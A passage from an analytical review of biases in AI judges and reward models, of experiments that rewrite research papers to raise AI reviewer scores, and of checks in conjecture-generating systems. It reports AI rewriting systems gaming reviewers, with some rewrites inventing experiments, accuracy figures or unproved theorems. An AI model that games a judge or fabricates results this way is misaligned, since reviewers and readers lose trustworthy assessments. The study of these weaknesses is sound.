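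If judges of mathematics react in the same way, calling a theorem "routine" could lower its rating more than calling it "profound" would raise it. Authors who described their results modestly would then be rated below those who added no comment. But "routine" can be an accurate description that helps the judge, whereas the label "GPT-2:" adds nothing the judge couldn't learn from the answer itself.

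### A direction inside the judge

Xu and colleagues also looked for the source of these changes inside three open models. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The points for answers with cues tended to lie away from those for the unaltered answers. For each type of cue, the shift was concentrated in roughly three to five directions.

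To test whether such a direction could change scores, they added it to the model's internal state while it judged an unaltered answer:

h′ = h + αv,

where h is the original state, v is the direction associated with the cue, and α sets the strength of the change. The text stayed the same. For the unfavourable authority cue, this moved Llama-3.1-8B's scores by an average of 1.62 points, compared with 0.21 for random directions of the same strength. Subtracting a direction when the answer did contain the cue removed 62% of the shift in scores.

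Directions taken from other types of cue moved the scores by an average of 0.71 points. The biases therefore seem to share part of their mechanism, although part of each is distinct. Xu and colleagues claim only that changing these directions is enough to change the score, not that the model always uses them to produce the bias.

This mechanism mainly explains why judges penalise unfavourable cues. Xu and colleagues estimated the directions from answers whose scores had changed by at least two points, and favourable prestige and authority cues barely changed the average score. The only favourable cue in their steering experiments was the claim of careful revision. They did not isolate a direction for favouring a famous name or a technical term.

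In mathematics, such a direction might also carry information about the theorem. A model has to represent the word "compact" to understand a statement about compact sets. Subtracting everything associated with technical vocabulary could make the judge less biased but also less able to tell theorems apart.

### Training judges to ignore the cues

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with additional training examples. They started with pairs of answers in which people had preferred one and neither contained the feature being corrected, such as jargon. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, then trained the reward model to score the preferred answer above the altered one. For jargon, they used 750 such pairs and 250 ordinary ones.

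| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration rate (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

The training clearly helped with jargon and vagueness, and the reward models scored about the same as before on a general benchmark. For the other three features, the intervals for miscalibration include zero. The small increases for sycophancy and structure suggest overcorrection, since the reward models had not preferred either feature more often than people did.

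After the training, the reward models chose jargon in about 22% of pairs, close to people's rate of 20.9%. Their miscalibration rate was still at least 33%, about what it would be if their choices were unrelated to people's. The models had learned to choose jargon less often, but these averages don't show that they had learned when it was appropriate.

Zhou and colleagues used a similar approach, with GPT-4o writing plausible answers that contained subtle errors and a misleading feature, such as a citation. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples of reasoning about pairs of good and misleading answers, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for choosing the better one. They trained judges that only produce a score to rate the good answer above several misleading ones at once.

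The overall error rate of the Qwen judge that explained its choices fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without the misleading answers reduced it only to 20.7%. Among judges that only produce scores, Qwen's error rate was 12.2%, compared with 33.3% after conventional training, and Llama's was 9.3%, compared with 31.2%. These figures combine all the biases that applied to each judge, and Zhou and colleagues do not report the improvement for authority separately.

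These judges may also have overcorrected. After training, the Qwen judge that explained its choices was correct on 72.1% of the original pairs and 77.4% of the pairs with misleading cues. Before training, the cues had lowered its accuracy from 71.8% to 61.4%. In most of the tests the cue favoured the worse answer, so a judge could do better by treating the cue as a sign of poor quality.

Penalizing technical language would be harmful in mathematics, where many good theorems need it. A judge trained only on pairs in which the technical version is worse could learn to mark down work in algebraic geometry. Its training would also need pairs in which the technical version is better because the plain one is false or incomplete, as when "bounded" replaces "compact".

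## Experiments that rewrite research papers without changing the findings

Research papers are better than everyday answers for testing the effect of grand framing, because they routinely contain claims of importance that reviewers have to decide whether to believe. Everyday answers rarely contain such claims. In several recent studies, language models reviewed a paper before and after researchers had its text rewritten, trying to keep its findings the same.

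Nearly all of these papers are about machine learning, where evidence usually comes from experiments. Many were submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major conference in the field. ICLR reviewers consider novelty and significance as well as soundness, so their scores are closer to judgments of mathematical importance than general ratings of answers are.

### Rewriting guided by the reviewer

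Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, collected more than 500 unpublished preprints and divided each into three zones. An AI system could freely rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, provided it added no scientific claims that the original did not support. It could rephrase the descriptions of methods and results but had to preserve the facts. It could not change the data, tables, figures, equations or proofs.

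A model reviewed each paper three times, using ICLR's guidelines and 10-point scale. The system revised the paper in response to the reviews and resubmitted it, for up to eight rounds. It kept a new version only if the reviews became more favourable.

| Reviewer | Original score | Final score | Gain | Papers that gained at least one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 1.47 | 87.0% |
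| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 1.24 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 0.91 | 58.4% |

The average gain was 1.21 points. Picking the best of eight noisy scores would produce some gain even if the rewriting had no effect, but the noise was small. Sonnet 4's scores for the same version had a standard deviation of about 0.28. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of eight three-review averages would exceed the true value by about

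1.42 × 0.28 ÷ √3 ≈ 0.23,

where 1.42 is the expected maximum of eight draws from a standard normal distribution. That is much less than 1.47.

The repeated search matters more. Yang and colleagues also tried three simpler methods on a subset of the papers.

| Method | Gain with Sonnet 4 | Gain with Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite of the whole paper | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Repeated rewriting of the abstract only | 0.46 | 0.27 |
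| Repeated revision with a fixed set of edits | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Full method | 1.53 | 1.02 |

An author who oversells a result once should therefore expect to gain much less than 1.21 points. That figure is more relevant to a program that can describe its own conjecture in many ways and keep the one that scores best. Using a different judge for the final decision would remove only part of the gain. On another subset, the rewritten papers gained 1.42 points from the model that had guided the rewriting and 0.88 from the other models.

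### How one paper rose from 3 to 6

Yang and colleagues describe one paper that proposed a way to measure the quality of dimensionality reduction, which compresses data with many variables into a few. Its evidence came from two datasets and five methods. Sonnet 4.5 gave the original version 3 out of 10, a rejection, and the rewritten version 6, just above the threshold for acceptance, although the datasets, methods and numerical results were the same. The review form allowed only the scores 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, so the score rose two steps. The paper's rating for contribution also rose, from 2 to 3 out of 4.

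Much of the new praise repeated the paper's own claims. The first review said that the work "addresses a genuine gap". The rewritten paper claimed to be the first of its kind, and the second review called it "the first" and the gap "fundamental". The rewrite also relabelled the two datasets as "complementary data regimes". The reviewer listed this phrase among the strengths, while still criticising the paper for using only two datasets. A judge of mathematics would make the same mistake if it praised a lemma for connecting two fields only because the introduction said so.

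One edit resembles the restatements of the theorem about even integers. The system took a bound on entropy that the paper already used and presented it as a formal proposition with a proof. The first review called the theory "not rigorously established", while the second acknowledged the proposition and asked only for deeper analysis. The system also made several other changes, so it's unclear how much the proposition contributed to the score.

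Some of the reviewer's changes of mind may have been reasonable. Writing out a proof can be a fair response to a complaint about rigour. The first review also criticised the paper for not analysing computational requirements, and the rewritten paper included such an analysis. Yang and colleagues count the missing analysis among the weaknesses that the rewrite merely disguised, but a correct analysis would be new content.

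They also asked three people to compare 30 pairs of papers without knowing which version was the original. Only 20 pairs scored high enough to meet the study's threshold for having the same scientific content. On a scale where 2 meant fully preserved, experimental setups averaged 1.93, results 1.60, and conclusions and main claims only 0.97. The rewriting had mostly preserved the experiments but often changed the conclusions drawn from them.

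### One automatic rewrite

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), Baumann, Pei and colleagues had language models rewrite 60 ICLR papers to raise their review scores. The model received each paper with an AI-written review and rewrote the paper once, at a cost of about 25 cents per paper. The experiment covered 24 conditions, combining four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a 10-point scale, and the gain was statistically significant in nearly every condition.

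The gain depended on which models rewrote and reviewed the papers. GPT-5.4's rewrites raised scores more than GPT-5.1's with all three reviewers. The two GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, which Baumann and colleagues attribute to models' preference for their own writing. However, both rewriters were GPT models, so the experiment cannot rule out that Claude's scores are less affected by rewriting in general.

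The rewrites made the papers more emphatic in some places and more cautious in others, with a larger net increase in hedging. The average rewrite added 52.4 hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", and removed 29.4. It added 33.5 emphatic words, such as "strong" and "robust", and removed 23.0.

The rewrites also sometimes changed the findings. Baumann and colleagues inspected five papers that had gained at least one point and found mostly stylistic changes. But one now contained an invented experiment with made-up accuracy figures, and another had a new theorem with no corresponding proof in the original. The average of 0.45 therefore reflects both presentation and fabricated content. A judge of importance would be especially likely to be misled by an invented theorem if it assumed that someone else had checked the proofs.

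### Clearer writing and inflated claims

One objection is that a clearer paper deserves a better score. Baumann and colleagues reply that the rewriting is fully automated, serves the reviewer's preferences and makes papers more alike. These are reasons to worry about the practice, but they don't show that the higher scores were undeserved. Yang and colleagues have a stronger answer, because clarity doesn't easily explain praise for two datasets that had not changed.

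The objection depends on distinguishing clarity edits, which make it easier to see what a paper has shown, from inflated claims, which present the result as stronger or more important than the content supports. *RIGOURATE* (2026) introduces a method for detecting exaggeration that similarly compares the claims in a paper's abstract and introduction with the evidence in the rest of the paper. By this standard, an emphatic sentence is not inflated if the evidence supports it.

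The theorem about even integers shows how to separate the two. Take the version about the ideal sheaf of Spec F₂. Replacing it with "The sum of two even integers is even" makes it clearer without claiming anything more. Adding the sentence about a deep harmony in arithmetic inflates its importance without making it clearer. Combining these two changes gives four texts:

| | No added claim | Added claim |
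|---|---|---|
| Sheaf version | s₀₀ | s₀₁ |
| Plain version | s₁₀ | s₁₁ |

Here each s is the judge's score. The average effects of the two changes are

clarity = ½[(s₁₀ − s₀₀) + (s₁₁ − s₀₁)]

inflation = ½[(s₀₁ − s₀₀) + (s₁₁ − s₁₀)].

The effects of clearer writing and of boasting add up to s₁₁ − s₀₀. An experiment that compares the original only with a version that is both clearer and more boastful measures this sum, so it cannot show how much of the gain was deserved. The same limitation applies to the overall gains of 1.21 and 0.45 points.

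Adoption rates in the eight-round experiment also suggest that polish was not the main cause. The system adopted 49.3% of the versions that repositioned the paper relative to earlier work, but only 27.8% of those that polished the prose, compared with 30.8% of all versions. The comparison is imperfect because most versions combined several edits, and a better account of earlier work can also make a paper clearer.

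*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) describes a test in which rephrased abstracts received higher scores for soundness and contribution. The new wording was slightly less predictable to GPT-2 XL, an older language model, than the original, whereas smoother prose would normally be more predictable. But predictability is only a rough measure of clarity, because a specific statement can be clearer than a vague one and still be less predictable.

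None of these experiments measured how much human reviewers would have raised their scores, so the results cannot be used to calculate a miscalibration rate.

### Overclaiming on its own

Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation*, tested overclaiming separately from other kinds of edit. They changed only the abstracts of 300 ICLR papers, so the reviewer could still compare each abstract's claims with the rest of the paper. In the overclaiming condition, a model rewrote the abstract to exaggerate the work's novelty, significance and impact in formal academic language. The researchers discarded any rewrite that differed too much from the original in meaning or fluency.

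Seven AI reviewers scored the papers. Two were general-purpose models, three had special training in reviewing, and two combined several agents.

| Change to the abstract | Mean change in score | Range across reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaiming | −0.05 | −0.18 to +0.01 |
| More complex vocabulary and syntax | −0.08 | −0.16 to +0.01 |
| Extra length | −0.06 | −0.12 to −0.01 |
| Reordering to emphasise the main result | −0.08 | −0.22 to +0.01 |
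| Appeals to values such as safety | −0.10 | −0.15 to +0.01 |
| Emphasis on effort and difficulty | −0.05 | −0.12 to +0.01 |

On average, neither overclaiming nor complex language helped. These reviewers may have recognised the exaggeration, or a few sentences in the abstract may have had little effect on their judgment of the whole paper.

Chen and colleagues argue that the averages obscure a weakness. Papers that originally scored below a reviewer's average gained 0.13 to 0.88 points with overclaiming, while the others lost 0.04 to 0.54. If overclaiming really caused these changes, it would mostly help weak papers, which would be especially harmful when a judge has to sort trivial theorems from important ones.

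But the same pattern could arise even if the reviewer didn't reward overclaiming. Suppose two papers both deserve a 6, but accidents of wording lead the reviewer to give one a 5 and the other a 7. A neutral paraphrase removes the accidents, so both papers score 6, and the first gains a point while the second loses one. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by ones closer to the average.

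Chen and colleagues say they ruled this out by turning off random sampling, so that a reviewer always gave the same text the same score. That does not remove variation between different wordings of the same text. The other edits also produced the pattern. Extra length, for example, raised the scores of low-scoring papers by 0.11 to 0.75 points. Comparing the scores of overclaiming versions and neutral paraphrases of the same papers would show whether exaggeration has any additional effect.

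They then tried up to ten versions of each edit on 93 papers, using three of the reviewers. For overclaiming, a single fixed instruction missed 65% to 68% of the papers whose scores at least one version could raise. Again, chance could account for much of this. If every version had an independent 10% chance of raising the score, the share of papers with at least one success in ten attempts would be

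1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

The result is a good reason not to let authors try many descriptions, but it doesn't show that a typical overclaim works.

An earlier and much smaller test is also inconclusive. In *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) added exaggerated sentences to the abstract and conclusion of one paper. GPT-4o scored each version five times, and the average rose from 85.8 to 88.4 out of 100. They take the increase as evidence that exaggeration influences the model, but report no significance test. The ten scores give a 95% interval of about −1.7 to 6.9 points for the difference, which includes zero. Two of the exaggerated version's five scores were 85, the same as the original's lowest score.

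In the same study, the researchers asked GPT-4o whether a paper had a strong research background and addressed an important question. It gave essentially the same answer from the title and abstract alone as from the full text. This is one example, but a model that relies so heavily on the abstract will judge a paper's importance mainly by the author's own description.

### Bold claims and technical vocabulary

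*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated claims about novelty from technical language. The study used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to rewrite 120 ICLR papers. For each of six features, the models wrote one version that strengthened it and one that weakened it. Five AI reviewers scored the papers under both a standard and a strict prompt.

| Feature | Strengthened | Weakened | Difference |
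|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Assertive claims and novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Formal technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Sophisticated vocabulary and syntax | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

The last column is the most useful because it compares two rewrites, as Reber and colleagues' method does, which cancels the side effects of rewriting. As in the overclaiming study, low scores tended to rise and high scores to fall, but comparing two versions of the same original largely removes this regression to the mean.

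Assertive claims about novelty made a difference of 0.54 points, about five times as much as formal technical language. Sophisticated vocabulary made almost no difference. At least for machine-learning papers, then, there is stronger evidence that grand framing has an effect than that difficult words do. But the instructions asked for more assertive wording of claims that the paper supported, so these results are more about confident wording than outright exaggeration.

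Cautious wording lowered scores more than assertive wording raised them, much as unfavourable labels moved scores more than favourable ones in Xu and colleagues' experiments. *When AI reviews science* (2026) also reports a penalty for cautious language, but no reward for confident language. *Style over Substance?* (2026) reports a substantial preference for confident rewrites, often large enough to reverse an accept-or-reject decision. These findings are compatible, because a model that penalises caution will prefer a confident version of a paper to a cautious one.

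The reviewers also differed greatly in how much wording affected their scores. Averaged over all six features, weakening the wording lowered Claude Sonnet 5's scores by about 0.33 points but left GPT-5.5's almost unchanged. Asking for strict reviews lowered scores by 1.36 points on average but did not consistently make the reviewers less sensitive to wording.

### The missing test on mathematics papers

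Nobody appears to have published a rewriting experiment on mathematics papers. One example in the overclaiming study comes close, a theoretical paper about why certain large neural networks learn well from high-dimensional data. In the original abstract, the analysis "shows" how a standard training technique simplifies the network. The rewritten abstract presented the same result as the paper's central contribution and a "theoretical demonstration". The AI reviewer's description of the contribution changed from "a theoretical foundation" to "a novel theoretical framework", and its score rose by one point. Chen and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such a change would work.

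A much larger study includes mathematics, but it compares different papers instead of rewriting them. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, analysed 99,245 journal articles from the UK's 2021 national research assessment. ChatGPT models scored each article from 1 to 4 based on its title and abstract. About 17.5% of the abstracts contained at least one of 282 phrases that claim novelty, such as "study provides new". Articles with these phrases scored on average 0.08 to 0.11 points higher than the rest in each of four broad groups of fields, one of which combines mathematics with engineering and the physical sciences.

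Papers that claim to be new may well be more original, so this difference does not show that the phrases raised the scores. Kousha and Thelwall could not compare each article with its own human rating, because the assessment had deleted those ratings and only departmental averages remained. In 30 of 34 subject areas, the phrases were more strongly associated with scores for originality than with those for significance or rigour. A judge could therefore be more sensitive to claims of novelty than to claims of importance.

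Results from machine learning may understate the problem in mathematics. Yang and colleagues found that when papers had concrete experimental gaps, such as tests on a single dataset, their scores stopped rising at about 5.0 to 5.5, however the system presented the papers. A trivial theorem with a correct proof has no such gap, so a reviewer can object only that it doesn't matter, and grand framing is meant to counter that objection.

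## Systems that generate conjectures and the checks they place around model judges

A program that generates conjectures can also describe them in grand terms. Three recent systems combine a model judge with checks, including formal statements in Lean, partial proofs and literature searches. In their main experiments, none of the three research groups reworded a conjecture to see whether the judge's score would change, but their designs show which prestige cues reach the judge. Other researchers have tried to compute triviality or novelty with less reliance on a model's judgment.

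### Scores for major conjectures

In *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures*, Wong, Zeng and colleagues (2025) set out to find conjectures on the scale of the Riemann hypothesis. They report that simply asking a language model for a new conjecture tends to fail because the model rephrases a famous conjecture, extends an existing theory in a natural direction, or produces "grand sounding narratives" with no new object or checkable claim.

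Their system works in three stages. GPT Pro first searches areas of mathematics that already have partial results and unexplained patterns, under a prompt that forbids it to reuse the template of a famous conjecture. The same model then acts as a critic and gives each candidate three scores out of ten:

- Foundationality is high if the candidate concerns the basic structure of a subject and low if it concerns a local estimate.
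- Novelty is high if the candidate differs substantially from famous conjectures and natural extensions of known theories.
- Potential significance is high if a proof could reorganise a field or help other fields.

In the last stage, a script turns each candidate into a Lean statement and runs automatic checks on it. The table shows the critic's scores for six of the 20 candidates, with some titles shortened.

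| Candidate | Foundationality | Novelty | Potential significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Extendability Spectral Unification | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Spectral Discreteness in Yang–Mills Theory | 9.0 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Betti Foliation and Normal Function Rigidity | 8.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Boundary Layers and Global Solutions in Fluid Dynamics | 4.5 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| Quantum Entanglement and Prime Distributions | 3.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
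| Three Direction Conjecture List | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The critic gave low scores to some grand ideas, such as a supposed correspondence between quantum entanglement and prime numbers that had no construction connecting the two. But its scores for potential significance separated the candidates less sharply than its scores for novelty. The eight candidates with a foundationality of at least 7 averaged 8.1 for novelty, compared with about 3.3 for the ten that scored between 3.5 and 5. For potential significance, the averages were 6.9 and 4.8. The fluid dynamics candidate does not specify its equations, its boundary conditions or its central object, yet it matched the Betti foliation candidate on potential significance. This may be because the criterion is worded in terms of what would follow from a proof, and it is easy to imagine large consequences for a vague conjecture.

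Wong and colleagues did not ask mathematicians to score the candidates. They describe their prompts but do not print them, so other researchers cannot run the same judge on altered descriptions.

### What the Lean checks show

The Lean stage has three checks. Lean first parses the statement and confirms that its types are compatible. A search command called "exact?" then looks for a result in Mathlib that proves the statement directly. Finally, aesop, an automatic proof tool, tries to prove it from standard rules. All 20 candidates passed the first check, and neither tool proved any of them. Wong and colleagues treat both failures as signs that a candidate is new to Mathlib and not trivial.

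These results would be informative for a precise statement, but they would not measure its importance. Many facts are missing from Mathlib because nobody needs them, and aesop cannot prove many of those facts. Some of the dull variants in Gangloff's test could pass the checks for the same reason.

The Lean statements that Wong and colleagues print are much less informative than that. The candidate with the highest total score, on boundary extendability, has this form:

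for every object X, if A(X), P(X), I₁(X), I₂(X), I₃(X) and I₄(X), then R(X).

Here A(X) means that X belongs to the class "C013.object_class", P(X) means that it has the proxy "C013.proxy_object", and R(X) means that it satisfies "C013.relation". The I's stand for four numbered invariants. Wong and colleagues do not define any of these labels.

If Lean has no further information about the labels, nobody can prove or refute the statement. If some object satisfies all the conditions, the statement is true when R holds for every object and false when R holds for none, and nothing in Lean rules out either case. Both tools will therefore fail whatever the conjecture is about, so even a false claim would pass. In this format, "every even number is odd" becomes "every object in the class 'even.object_class' satisfies 'odd.relation'", which neither tool could prove.

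The format also removes the differences between candidates. In the simplified versions that Wong and colleagues print, the Betti foliation conjecture and the Three Direction Conjecture List have identical Lean statements apart from the candidate number in the labels. The critic gave the first scores of 8, 7 and 6, but gave 2 on everything to the second, which Wong and colleagues themselves describe as a list of research directions. The differences are all in the prose, which only the model judge evaluates.

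### The Yang–Mills candidate without its description

The candidate with the highest foundationality score concerns Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force. One of the Clay Institute's prize problems is to prove that the theory has a mass gap, meaning that every state other than the vacuum has at least some fixed positive energy. Physicists also study the theory through Wilson loops, quantities attached to closed curves. Under the "area law", the average value of a Wilson loop shrinks exponentially with the area the curve encloses. "Factorization" means roughly that distant loops behave independently.

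The candidate introduces an operator, L_loop, built from quantities related to Wilson loops. It assumes that a discrete spectrum, a mass gap, the area law and factorization "can all be recorded on the same object". It concludes that one discrete spectral structure determines the mass gap, the area law and the factorization.

Without the surrounding description, there is little to check. Wong and colleagues give no formula for L_loop, and "jointly determines" is not an equation. One reading is empty, because any three numbers a, b and c are the eigenvalues of the diagonal matrix with entries a, b and c. Three quantities can therefore always share a discrete spectrum. A checkable version would define L_loop and then make a specific claim, for instance that its smallest positive eigenvalue λ₁ equals the mass gap m:

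λ₁(L_loop) = m.

The candidate's link to the prize problem is also weak. The mass gap is one of its assumptions, so proving the candidate as written would not show that a mass gap exists. Yet Wong and colleagues' case for the candidate's significance "begins with the place of the underlying problem". Under the rule for famous problems, this link is a prestige cue because the text gives no precise route from the candidate to the problem.

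The remaining content is a suggestion to look for an operator on loops whose spectrum would explain three phenomena at once. That might be a good research programme, but it is much less than the title implies. Scoring this plain version and comparing the result with 9.0 would show how much the description contributed.

### Requiring a partial argument

*MECA* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) develops conjectures together with "mechanisms", which are partial arguments written out with their requirements, what they prove and the gap that remains. This makes it harder for a conjecture to pass on its description alone.

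Their example comes from optimisation. An algorithm moves from a point x to a better point, using a function h to penalise large moves. If a similar function g replaces h, how much does the new point change? Suppose that in some region h has curvature of at least μ in every direction, and that the curvatures of g and h differ by at most ε. Let y be the new point under g, and let d be the difference between the two new points. Comparing the conditions that make each new point optimal gives

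μ‖d‖² ≤ ε‖y − x‖ ‖d‖, and therefore ‖d‖ ≤ (ε/μ)‖y − x‖.

So similar penalties lead to similar moves. The argument works only if both new points stay inside the region, which is the gap recorded in the mechanism.

This format resembles the rule that a genuine link to an open problem must have the form "T together with H implies C". Here the gap serves as H. A vague claim to "shed light on" a conjecture would not qualify. A critic agent also has to replay each derivation, look for circular reasoning and test concrete cases.

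A separate research critic judges the proposal's value before this stage. It identifies the closest known result in a fixed collection of sources and assesses what the proposal would add. New terminology, arbitrary extra parameters and routine corollaries do not count as additions. A claim to unify two subjects counts only if resolving it would change something mathematical, such as a rate or the range of cases in which a theorem holds. These rules target grand framing and needless technical vocabulary, although a language model still decides whether a proposal breaks them.

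Near the end, an agent called the Final Challenger reviews the conjecture without seeing the mechanisms, so that a plausible partial proof cannot make up for a poor statement. It must explain what a proof, a refutation or partial progress would be worth. But it does receive the original research proposal, which describes the intended advance over known results, so it still sees some of the case for the conjecture.

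Long and colleagues used the system to produce 100 conjectures and gave each one to an automated prover for up to five hours. The prover proved 35, refuted 11 and left 54 unresolved. They attribute 44 of the unresolved cases to technical difficulty, six to missing assumptions, two to ambiguous wording and two to the lack of a concrete starting point for a proof.

Most of the statements were thus precise enough to work on, an advantage over the Yang–Mills candidate. But the test does not measure importance. Long and colleagues count both proofs and refutations as successes, so the theorem about even integers would count as a success if it got past the earlier reviews. The test also would not distinguish a hard but pointless problem from a hard and important one.

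In another experiment, Long and colleagues chose 20 papers from after 2023 that reported substantial advances, and assembled seven earlier papers as background for each. The system tried to reconstruct each later paper's main result from the background alone. An evaluator gave its best attempts an average of 69 out of 100, compared with 48 for a simpler process of drafting and revising. The system can therefore get fairly close to results that people found worth publishing. However, the researchers had chosen the target and described the area around it, so the system did not have to find the important problem itself.

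### A sceptical referee

*Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar, 2026) describes a system that records how theorems build on one another. An agent starts from a seed paper and follows citations to earlier and later work. For each relevant theorem, it notes the setting, hypotheses and conclusion. It then connects related theorems and describes what changed between them and what new idea the change needed. The graph can suggest a next step, such as extending a theorem to a setting where somebody has already proved a special case.

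The agent may write up to 1,500 words about the evidence for its conjecture and why the conjecture is worth pursuing. But the model judges receive only the definitions and the statement, which together are limited to 300 words and must leave out motivation. These restrictions are a simple defence against grand framing and vague links to famous problems. They do less against fashionable objects and heavy notation, because an author can include both in the statement.

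The referee is an agent that can search the literature and run computations. Its prompt includes the line "the burden of proof is on the conjecture". The referee must look for counterexamples, earlier results and short proofs, and it can reach a favourable verdict only if it supplies specific evidence.

| Verdict | Evidence the referee must give |
|---|---|
| Plausible | The cases it checked and what each one showed |
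| New | The closest earlier results and how the conjecture goes beyond them |
| Not easy | Its own attempt at a solution and where it got stuck |
| Significant | What people would learn from settling the conjecture that they do not already understand |

Without this evidence, the referee must answer "cannot assess". If it considers the conjecture routine, false or already known, it must raise a "blocking" objection. A model from a different company then checks every serious objection, and the conjecture fails if a blocking objection survives.

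These checks protect against unfair rejection better than against inflated claims. The second model examines objections but not favourable verdicts, so it may have nothing to check if technical vocabulary convinces a referee that a routine conjecture is significant. The main experiment reduced this risk by using three referees from different companies, although models from different companies can share a bias. Evidence of significance is also easier to invent than the other kinds. A referee that claims a counterexample has to produce one, but its statement about what people would learn can repeat what the vocabulary suggests.

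### Preferences for ambitious conjectures

Kambhamettu and colleagues compared the graph-building agent with an agent that had no prescribed method. Both used the same model and budget, and each wrote one conjecture for each of 30 seed papers. Three models then chose which conjecture in each pair would contribute more to research. Each model saw every pair in both orders and was counted as undecided on a pair if its choice changed with the order.

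The judges preferred the graph-based conjecture in 50 of 90 cases and the other in 29, with 11 ties. Excluding ties, they preferred the graph-based conjecture 63% of the time, with a 95% interval from 52% to 73%. But the three models judged the same pairs, so their choices were not independent. When Kambhamettu and colleagues treated each seed paper as a single observation, the interval widened to 47–79%, which includes 50%, or no preference.

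The judges also compared the conjectures on separate criteria.

| Criterion | Share preferring the graph-based conjecture, ties excluded |
|---|---|
| Significance | 66% |
| Ambition | 64% |
| Insight | 63% |
| Novelty | 58% |
| Clarity | 46% |
| Plausibility | 32% |

Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that model judges may favour conjectures that "sound ambitious". In one of their examples, it is hard to tell whether this happened. In Wythoff Nim, two players take counters from two piles, and the losing positions follow a regular pattern. The seed paper proved that if someone relabels finitely many positions as wins or losses, the losing positions eventually return to the original pattern, apart from a shift. The unconstrained agent proposed a refinement for the case where the relabelled positions form a rectangle. The graph-building agent proposed a formula for every finite relabelling in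 a family of related games.

The judges preferred the broader conjecture, but its wording may not be the reason. It makes a much larger claim, so they may have been right, and the prompt told them to consider ambition. Each comparison involved two different conjectures, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of an ambitious claim from the effect of an ambitious description.

In the study, a mathematician who was an author of 12 of the seed papers compared the conjectures for those papers without knowing which agent had written them. The expert preferred the graph-based conjecture for eight papers and agreed with the majority of the models on nine. By the measure used for jargon, the models' miscalibration rate was 25%, but with only 12 pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 53%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.47, indicating moderate agreement.

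This is encouraging because few studies compare models' views on which conjectures are worth working on with a mathematician's. But it reflects one person's judgment and cannot reveal a bias that the expert shares with the models.

### Automatic tests of triviality and novelty

A computed measure could in principle avoid a judge's reactions to words. *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) describes AViD, which extracts the theorems from a paper, translates them into Lean and tests whether they are trivial or already known. AViD first tries six automatic proof tools, including aesop. If they all fail, it searches Mathlib and then two large collections of published statements, where a language model decides whether any match is equivalent to the theorem.

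AViD extracts only the formal parts of a paper, so praise in the introduction has no effect. Complicated notation is a bigger problem because it can make a trivial theorem pass as non-trivial, even when no model is judging its importance. In Porto's final test, aesop proved that the sum of four even numbers is even, but in earlier runs with a more complex Lean version of the same theorem, it exceeded its time limit more than tenfold.

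Translating a theorem into Lean can also change its meaning. A congruent number is the area of a right triangle whose sides are all rational. One model defined the term in Lean as just "True", and Lean accepted the definition. Porto added further checks, but they did not catch other kinds of mistranslation, and he concludes that a person still has to compare the Lean version with the original.

A reworded old theorem could look new if the search failed to recognise it, but often the earlier source is not in the collection being searched. Porto searched by exact name for 12 earlier works that had made later papers redundant and found none of them in either collection. A verdict of novelty may therefore mean only that the earlier source is missing, and a theorem that is new is not necessarily important.

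### Measures of surprise and resemblance

*Proof Perplexity* (Das and Banerjee, 2026) measures how surprising a formal proof is relative to Mathlib. Each step gets two scores between 0 and 1. The first is high if an automated search can rebuild the step with little effort, and the second is high if the step resembles existing material in some area of Mathlib. The step's surprise is −ln α, where α is the lower score.

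They applied this to Claude's proof that more than two-thirds of the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the line where the Riemann hypothesis places all of them. One step, a rank-trace inequality, had a size of 150, and the search rebuilt it with a cost of 13. Its first score was

1 − 13/150 ≈ 0.91,

so its ingredients were easy to find. Its second score was only 0.048, because Mathlib contains little that resembles the way the step combines them. The surprise was therefore −ln 0.048 ≈ 3.04. Anthropic's report on the proof had independently identified this inequality as the new idea.

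The overall score is less convincing. It weights each step by its size, and one step had a size of 64,703,611, so the inequality that contains the new idea accounts for less than 0.001% of the total weight. Another step, a classical inequality that von Neumann proved in 1937, received the maximum surprise only because Mathlib did not include it.

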